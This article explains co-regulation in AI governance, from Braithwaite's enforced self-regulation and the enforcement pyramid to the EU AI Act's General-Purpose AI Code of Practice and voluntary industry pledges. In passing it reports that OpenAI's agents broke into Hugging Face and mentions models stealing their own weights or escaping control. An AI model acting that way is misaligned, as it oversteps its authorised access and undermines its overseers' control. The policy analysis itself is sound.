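# Co-regulation and codes of practice in AI governance

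## What co-regulation is and how it differs from voluntary pledges

In co-regulation, a law sets duties or aims, private parties help write the detailed rules for meeting them, and a public authority can act if those rules fail. It lies between direct regulation, where the state writes and enforces the detailed rules itself, and self-regulation, where firms write and apply their own rules without being legally required to.

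The main example in artificial intelligence comes from the European Union, whose AI Act has been in force since August 2024. The Act places general duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are the companies that develop models able to perform a wide range of tasks and place them on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm in the EU that comes from such models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), provides it. A provider may sign the Code or show compliance in another way, but the duties bind it in either case. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, enforces these duties. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, explains that the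 Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

AI companies have also signed many pledges that are not backed by law. Like the Code, these pledges list commitments on testing, security and disclosure, along with the companies that signed. They differ from the Code in what happens to a company that breaks its commitments or never makes any. The theory of co-regulation grew out of the problem of how to deal with such companies.

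### Enforced self-regulation

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, starts from the problem that the state cannot afford to inspect every factory, mine and ledger. Firms can often afford to inspect their own operations. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association the following year. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the parent company sent inspectors unannounced twice a year, usually three at a time, for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Company inspectors also know the products better and can set traps, as when one manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them.

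But a firm that can regulate itself well may not want to, which Braithwaite called the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. Companies will stop violations that cost them money, and some that cost nothing to stop, but they will commonly ignore advice that would hurt them. The proposal therefore still relies on the firm's knowledge but doesn't let it choose whether to regulate itself.

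Under this model, the government compels each company to write a set of rules fitted to its own business. A regulatory agency either approves the draft or sends it back as too lax, and citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment on the draft. The agency may not approve rules that fall short of the minimum standards set in legislation. The company then sets up a compliance group, independent of the managers it monitors, which looks for violations and recommends discipline. If management overrules the group, the head of compliance must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors mostly audit the compliance group, but occasionally spot-check the business itself. The state can prosecute the company for breaking its own rules.

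Braithwaite could point to precedents for prosecuting someone under privately written rules. American mining regulations let operators submit their own plans for supporting the roof of a mine. In a 1981 case, a mine roof had fallen and killed a miner, and an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received sixty days in prison for not following the plan the Labor Department had approved. In another case, Chrysler had departed from the specifications in its approved application but argued that its cars still met federal emission limits. The court upheld the penalties. Once the agency has approved a firm's rule, the firm has to follow it, even if it could meet the general standard another way.

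Most of the reasons for enforced self-regulation are that its rules can suit each company better and change faster. A rule that covers all companies tends to be either enormously long or too vague to enforce. Braithwaite's example was the duty to keep "true and fair" accounts, which prosecutors struggle to use because a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to defend its books. Rules for a single company can be short and exact. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, a general rule may take years of drafting and objections. Under enforced self-regulation, every firm would have to write new rules immediately, and the willing ones would already be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. Braithwaite also expected companies to feel more committed to rules they had written, to find cheaper and better controls than officials would, and to bear more of the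 cost of their own supervision.

Braithwaite acknowledged that some of the objections are serious. Company lawyers would study the draft rules more carefully than any civil servant and would get loopholes past the agency. Braithwaite had no satisfactory answer to this, except that businesses find ways around every system of control and that complex general laws may offer more ways around them. Another worry is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Campaigners who would fight a lax national standard may never hear about one factory's permit. Braithwaite therefore held that firms should not negotiate certain limits at all. The maximum level of coal dust in a mine, for instance, should be set nationally, and a mine that cannot meet it should close. Even in the original scheme, then, someone other than the firm decides how much risk is acceptable.

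Readers of early drafts worried most about whether a compliance group could be independent of the company that pays it. Braithwaite replied that drug companies' compliance staff often won internal battles against executives who put profit first. That evidence came largely from interviews with executives (over 200, in fifty companies), who had some interest in making themselves look good. No country had tried the whole model, but parts of it existed in aviation, mining and drug testing, and Braithwaite offered these as material for research that was still needed.

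### The enforcement pyramid and tripartism

Ten years later, Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres built the idea into a wider theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They treated enforced self-regulation as a middle path between leaving an industry to itself and prescribing its conduct in detail. They also described how a regulator should respond to what firms do.

Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known device is the enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the rules and tries to persuade. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties. *Responsive regulation in practice* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) summarises the top of the pyramid as criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. The regulator moves up when a firm resists and back down when it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite took this from tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy in which a player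 responds to cooperation or defection in kind. They described it as "provokable but forgiving".

The mild measures at the base of the enforcement pyramid depend on the severe ones at the top. A firm that receives friendly advice from an inspector will consider what happens if it ignores the advice. If it expects a warning, then a fine, and possibly the loss of its licence, its best option is to cooperate early, and the regulator seldom has to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that the tougher the sanctions a regulator can use, the less often it will need them. Punishing firms from the start would waste this advantage, since many comply willingly when they think the regulator treats them fairly.

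However, a drastic sanction is not enough without a range of lesser ones below it, as Braithwaite stressed in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, the legal scholar Colin Scott describes a "broken pyramid", in which the regulator can only warn a firm or close it down. Most breaches do not justify closing a firm, so firms do not believe the threat. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007 fills this gap by letting the regulator issue a compliance notice, obtain a written undertaking, seek a prohibition order or demand a fixed payment before it prosecutes.

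Lawyers object that, under the pyramid, regulators treat identical breaches differently depending on how cooperative the offender is. Scott answers that regulators should publish their enforcement policies so that firms can predict what will happen. He also reports that most regulators he has asked describe something like a pyramid when they explain their own work, and the Australian Taxation Office redesigned its enforcement around one. This is good evidence that regulators find the idea useful, but weaker evidence that it improves compliance.

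A regulator that persuades and negotiates with firms may end up too close to them. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was tripartism, which brings in public interest groups as a third party. Such a group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take violators to court. A firm would then have to win over both the regulator and its critics, and the group would see if the regulator conceded too much. But firms can capture these groups too, and some groups may pursue symbolic punishments that do nothing for compliance. Scott judges the theoretical case for tripartism very strong but its empirical support much less developed, and notes that lawmakers took far less interest in it than in the pyramid.

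### Management-based regulation

Management-based regulation is a related approach in which the law requires a firm to plan for and manage its risks without prescribing particular measures. It leaves out the step in which the regulator approves the firm's rules. Braithwaite's article describes an early case in which American companies that stored oil had to prepare a plan against spills and have an engineer certify it, but the environmental agency reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred. Similarly, to deal with songs that promoted drug use, the broadcasting regulator required stations to have a responsible employee review questionable records before they went on air, but did not define what made a lyric unacceptable.

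Under enforced self-regulation, by contrast, the agency reads the rules in advance, and its approval gives them legal force. The enforcement pyramid concerns what a regulator does after finding a problem, and a regulator can use it with either kind of law. Writers who stress the state's role in overseeing a firm's self-regulation also use the term meta-regulation. Scott points out that the state then trusts firms more but also has to verify more, which takes considerable expertise.

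The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is management-based in this sense. Unlike Braithwaite's 1982 model, which called for a separate rulebook for each firm, the Code is a single text that any provider can sign.

### The EU's legal definition

In their 2003 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission defined co-regulation as a mechanism by which a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in a field with achieving objectives set by the legislature. These parties can be companies, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations. The agreement defined self-regulation as the adoption of common guidelines by such parties, among themselves and for themselves.

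The institutions also excluded both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices are at stake, and where rules must apply uniformly in all member states. A code under the AI Act would have fitted badly with these exclusions, because the Act applies uniformly across the EU and counts harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address. In 2016, however, the three institutions replaced the agreement with a new one that contains neither the definition nor the exclusions. The 2003 wording is still a convenient test, but it no longer applies. The reason for the exclusions still holds, since a company has a weak claim to decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable.

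By then EU practice was already moving towards codes. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* traces this change in digital policy, where officials had long regarded codes of conduct as a poor substitute for law. Large platforms agreed to a code on illegal hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018, which critics faulted for lacking enforcement. A stronger disinformation code followed in 2022, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then gave such codes a formal role. According to the paper, the closest model for the AI code is the EU's data protection law, under which companies can use an approved code to help show compliance.

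Some scholars argued for co-regulation of AI early on. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, Clarke (2019) argued that parliament should set the requirements, the sanctions and the regulators' powers, and leave the detailed obligations to an independent body. That body would represent every group with a stake, including the people AI systems affect. Clarke's reason was that existing codes and guidelines covered only a fraction of what was needed and that nobody could enforce them.

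### Pledges with no law beneath them

The 2003 definition requires a legislative act, and the commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023 were not based on one. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same matters came into force, and the White House set up no mechanism to check whether companies kept them.

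In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

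The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Scores also varied between promises. Companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, with 11 scoring zero, and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but many of them earned those points by default because they made no image or audio models.

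These figures measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the pledge on public reporting. A firm may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Other scoring was lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse from detection. The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues add that there is still little evidence on whether binding rules work better. Eighteen months after the first signatures, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and nobody had the power to demand evidence for the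 rest.

Publicity can still work as a sanction. Scott describes British inspectorates that had no formal powers over the public bodies they watched, so they used the press to shame offenders. A scorecard like this one applies the same method to AI companies. Scott calls the method an imperfect invention born of necessity. It works only on organisations that fear bad publicity.

The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. This resembles the first step of Braithwaite's model, in which the firm drafts its own rules, but no regulator can reject the draft and the company faces no legal penalty for departing from it.

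Other governments have produced texts of the same kind:

- The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a scheme in which companies can report publicly on how they follow it.
- Canada's voluntary code of 2023 asks developers and managers of generative AI systems to commit to principles such as safety, fairness and human oversight.
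- Singapore's framework for generative AI, from 2024, offers guidance in nine areas, from accountability to incident reporting, and has no legal force.
- In the Paris Call of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies joined several governments in promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported, Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth.

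The White House returned to pledges on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

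Inside the company, this is close to what Braithwaite proposed, but almost nothing outside the company enforces it. The accord creates no legal duty, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". Self-regulation can work tolerably well when governments threaten to legislate if it fails, and Scott credits such threats with part of the success of advertising standards in Europe. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation, so the threat is weak for now.

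The most important difference is whether bad news has to reach the regulator. In Braithwaite's scheme, a compliance director whom management overrules must tell the regulator or face prosecution. Braithwaite also considered having the director report to a committee of the board instead, but listed this among the weaker options, and it is roughly what the accord provides. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

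## How the EU code was drafted and what legal effect it has

### From "mandatory self-regulation" to Article 56

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament preferred to write into the law itself separate duties for "foundation models", a common name for much the same technology. Neither the Council nor the Parliament suggested a code of practice.

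That idea apparently came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the three governments circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", along with compulsory model cards (short documents describing a model), which European standards could supplement later. Parliament, Council and Commission negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in closed talks. Those talks left no public record, so the link to the paper is likely but not certain.

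The Act deals with the apparent contradiction in mandatory self-regulation by making the duties mandatory and the code optional. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover "at least" these duties. The three governments got the codes they had asked for, but backed by legal duties.

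Lawmakers intended such a code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard existed. They set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and opened a public consultation that drew 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting at the end of September. The office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it technically, and how companies should manage it internally. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each one.

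The 13 people who chaired the groups drafted the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes them as independent experts. The AI Office selected them and did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal.

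Independent experts chaired the drafting of the AI code, which is unusual for EU rules. Under data protection law, companies and their associations draft the codes of conduct. European standards bodies draft harmonised standards and must reach consensus on them. The chairs of the AI code did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants had rejected. Yet Article 56 of the AI Act mentions independent experts only in a list of parties that "may support the process".

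The chairs did not have complete freedom over the text. The AI Office ran the process and gave them legal advice. It also removed the template for the public summary of training content from their work, although Article 56 lists the summary among the matters for a code. As a result, every provider must use the official template, whether or not it has signed the Code. The chairs also needed a text that companies would sign and the Commission would accept. There was no formal vote, and no single group controlled the drafting, signing and approval, so it is hard to say who is responsible for any particular rule.

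Governments had little influence at this stage. The AI Board, which represents the member states, did not exist until the end of 2024, after drafting had started, and the national authorities were not yet operating. The European Parliament, which Article 56 doesn't mention, could comment in every round.

The code grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. The third draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk. The final version has 12, ten of them in the safety and security chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The lower count does not by itself mean weaker rules, since drafters can merge commitments.

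### The companies' access to the drafters

The AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups, academics and other companies could send written comments, but their only official meetings with the chairs were four large plenaries, where few of them got to speak. Critics objected because the companies that stood to gain most from lenient rules had the most direct contact with the drafters. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed countering capture by including public interest groups in the same negotiations as companies, but the workshops excluded them.

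A law professor who co-chaired the copyright work has defended the arrangement. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while everyone else may only support the process. Only providers bear the duties and can sign the Code, and they know best how their models work. Chairs could meet any other group that asked.

The point about knowledge is strong, and it was Braithwaite's own reason for letting firms write their rules. The wording of Article 56 shows that the workshops were lawful, but not that they were balanced. Private meetings on request are also a poor substitute for scheduled ones, especially for organisations with few staff. Outsiders can compare the published drafts, but they will struggle to tell which changes came from the workshops. The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting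 until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

### Lobbying and calls for delay

In the summer of 2025, several European AI companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act for two years, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline and, as Andrews pointed out in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, three weeks before the duties took effect. The members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act spoke of "intense lobbying" but judged that the compromise kept the core protections.

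The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It did so partly because the harmonised standards for those systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The duties for general-purpose models had by then applied for almost a year. The chairs had finished the code about ten weeks late, but before those duties took effect. A process requiring consensus would probably not have finished in time.

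### From publication to legal effect

Publication gave the Code no legal force. Providers could then sign it to declare that they intend to use it to show compliance with the Act. But the Act refers to an "approved" code, so the authorities still had to endorse the text. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* that the Commission issued its opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board separately reached the same conclusion. The duties began to apply on 2 August, and signatories could then rely on the Code.

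Until shortly before that, it was unclear what counted as approval. The original Article 56 contained two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code adequately covered the legal duties. In the other, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on. The article used the word "approve" only for the second procedure, and the Commission's published Q&A seemed to require that procedure. Eight days after the Code appeared, the Commission announced in its guidelines that an adequacy assessment was enough.

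The 2026 amendment supports this reading. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". Article 53 still contains the word "approved", but the separate approval procedure no longer exists, so the word can now sensibly mean only an adequacy assessment.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and listed xAI separately. The page does not explain why the list is shorter than in 2025. New signatures may take time to appear, according to the page, but that would not explain why names have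 been removed. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went further than the Act, and would hold back AI in Europe.

A code can go further than the Act, since Article 56 sets only the minimum that a code should cover. A company that objects to this can decline to sign and follow the Act alone, as Meta did. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing, because a company outside the Code has to work out for itself what the Commission will regard as sufficient, without an agreed text to cite.

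xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Article 56 expressly allows the reverse: a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit itself to the duties in Article 53. It has no provision for a company that takes on the safety commitments and leaves out the rest. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and its guidelines treat the loss of benefits as limited to the chapters a company leaves out. In practice, then, the Code works as three codes that companies can sign separately.

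Under Article 53, a provider that neither adheres to the Code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not define these means. Such a provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that they had a choice, although the Commission had clearly made signing easier than refusing.

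Signatories also get continued access to the regulator through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the task force first met at the end of January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat a company as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Some papers on the AI Act mistakenly attribute this effect to the Code. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

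The wording of the AI Act suggests that adhering to the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. In the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a standard is published. The next sentence grants the presumption of conformity, and it mentions only harmonised standards. Article 55 contains the same rule for models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows. The Code's statement of objectives is also often cited against the presumption, because it describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance and adds that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. This is weaker evidence, since a presumption isn't conclusive either and an authority can rebut it.

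The recitals of the European Union's July 2026 amending regulation describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and state that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The papers that claim a presumption are therefore wrong. A signatory can offer its adherence to a code as evidence, but the Commission still decides in each case whether it has met its duties.

The Code is also weaker than the rulebooks in Braithwaite's 1982 proposal, because a signatory's legal duties still come from the Act. Braithwaite's rulebooks would have become enforceable against the firm once the regulator approved them.

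No harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet exists as an alternative to the Code, and months after the Code came out the Commission had not requested one. The 2026 regulation tells the Commission to request further standards, but these concern high-risk systems.

### General validity and the 2026 amendment

Article 56 originally also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act. The Act never defined the phrase. The copyright co-chair reads it as making the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for non-signatories. On this reading, the Commission could have made a voluntary code compulsory, which would have removed Meta's alternative.

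The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, removed this power when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It replaced the whole of Article 56(6), and the new paragraph does not provide for approval by implementing act or for general validity. The lawmakers reasoned that a code with such limited legal effect does not need formal approval. The Commission can therefore no longer extend the Code to companies that have not signed it, and those companies can still propose their own means of compliance.

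Under the same paragraph, the Commission alone now assesses whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously the AI Office and the Board did this together. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the change mainly affects the member states, whose Board now only advises. The Commission also organises the drafting and supervises the companies that use the code.

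Article 56 still gives the Commission a way to impose binding rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that paragraph 9 is unchanged. Under that paragraph, the Commission could impose "common rules" on every provider by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. This gave companies a reason to cooperate during the drafting, because rules written by the Commission alone might have been stricter. According to Scott, this kind of threat makes self-regulation work tolerably well.

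The threat is weaker now that the Commission has found the Code adequate. The Commission must still monitor whether codes achieve their objectives, so it could presumably set common rules later, but only after reversing its own finding. It cannot simply make a working code binding on everyone, which seems to have been the purpose of general validity.

### Other codes under the AI Act

The EU has since used the same method for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It supports the transparency duties in Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, although companies whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months to start marking their output. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. It has more signatories than the 2025 Code partly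 because it is also meant for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, while only developers of general-purpose models can sign the 2025 Code. The amendment treats the two codes alike in most respects. The Commission judges whether the marking code is adequate and can set common rules if it is not, but it can no longer approve the code by implementing act.

The codes of conduct under Article 95 are weaker. The AI Office and the member states encourage companies or their associations to write them, mainly so that providers of AI systems that are not high-risk will voluntarily apply some of the requirements for high-risk ones. No legal duty underlies these commitments, so the codes are a form of self-regulation even though the AI Act provides for them.

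## What the code requires of developers and how it is enforced

### Which models are covered

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform, which leaves some companies unsure whether their models qualify. In guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission therefore said that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

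Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23, operations, so the model is covered. With 1 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 6 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The threshold is only an indication, and a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be covered even if its training used 10^24 operations.

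The Act itself presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

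A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the 10-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2 × 10^23 operations. Further training on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, or 1% of the original, so the company would not become a provider unless it trained on more than 3.3 trillion tokens. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original computing power, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Nearly every business that adapts a model stays below the threshold, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

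### The transparency and copyright chapters

Signatories to the transparency chapter fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and the energy used to train it. They share part of this information with companies that build on the model and give the AI Office more on request. Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, obey machine-readable opt-outs on websites, and do not bypass paywalls or collect data from known piracy sites. They also give rightholders a contact point for complaints and take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works.

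### The safety and security chapter, step by step

The third chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Each provider first writes a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it will assess and reduce its models' risks. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the first such model goes on the market, send the AI Office a copy within five business days, and review it every year.

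The company then identifies each model's risks. It must always consider four: that the model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that people lose control of it, that it enables cyberattacks, and that it manipulates people on a large scale. The company must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

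Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using limits it has set itself. It defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier its models have not yet reached. A tier might be defined as the ability to guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. The company leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is still too high, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then assess it again. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much risk is too much. Braithwaite wanted the state to set certain limits, such as the level of coal dust in a mine, but the chapter contains no limits of that kind.

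Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures affect how the model behaves and who can use it. They include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, including by the company's own staff or the model itself.

By the time the model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

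After release, the company must report serious incidents. Its first report is due within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

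The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A company does not have to report near misses, but must use them to identify risks, and must reassess its framework if they suggest the risks are no longer acceptable.

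### Interpreting an open-ended measure

Much of the chapter is less exact than these deadlines. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for systemic risk, give the people responsible appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses how to interpret this commitment and concentrates on the first part, Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

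The measure divides responsibility into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risks, while the executives in charge of research and products would own them, which means managing them day to day. A chief risk officer would support and monitor those executives, and internal auditors would give the board assurance that the arrangement works.

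The report applies the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the measure. It also draws on two principles of EU law: proportionality, which means a duty should not demand more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which means a provision should have practical effect.

The code's wording requires a developer with 60 employees and no audit department to make someone responsible for assurance, but not to create a department. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe who does what, so an informal understanding is not enough. Assurance is meant to be an independent check, so the head of research could not audit the research team. Proportionality suggests that a part-time outside auditor might suffice.

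The report also compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist does not bind companies or courts, but the Commission published it and supervises the companies, so a signatory that ignores it will probably have to explain why. The checklist can therefore make an open-ended measure more precise without anyone amending the Code, although companies signed before they could see the checklist.

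### How the chapter compares with Braithwaite's model

In enforced self-regulation, the regulator approves a firm's rules and can punish the firm for breaking them. Under the safety and security chapter, the AI Office receives a company's framework and model report but approves neither, and the company can release its model without waiting for a reply. If the office thinks a framework is too weak, it has to use its general powers afterwards.

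The chapter does not meet the second condition either. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for infringing the Act, for withholding information or access to a model, and for disobeying a demand for corrective measures. It does not make departing from the Code, or from a signatory's own framework, an offence. A signatory that exceeds its own risk limit gives the Commission good evidence against it, but can still argue that it met the legal duty in some other way. Chrysler made that argument and lost because the regulator had approved its specifications.

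The Act provides one way to make a company's promises binding. If the Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk and opens talks with the provider, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by decision under Article 93. This is close to Braithwaite's approved rulebook, but it applies to only one company at a time and only after a problem has appeared.

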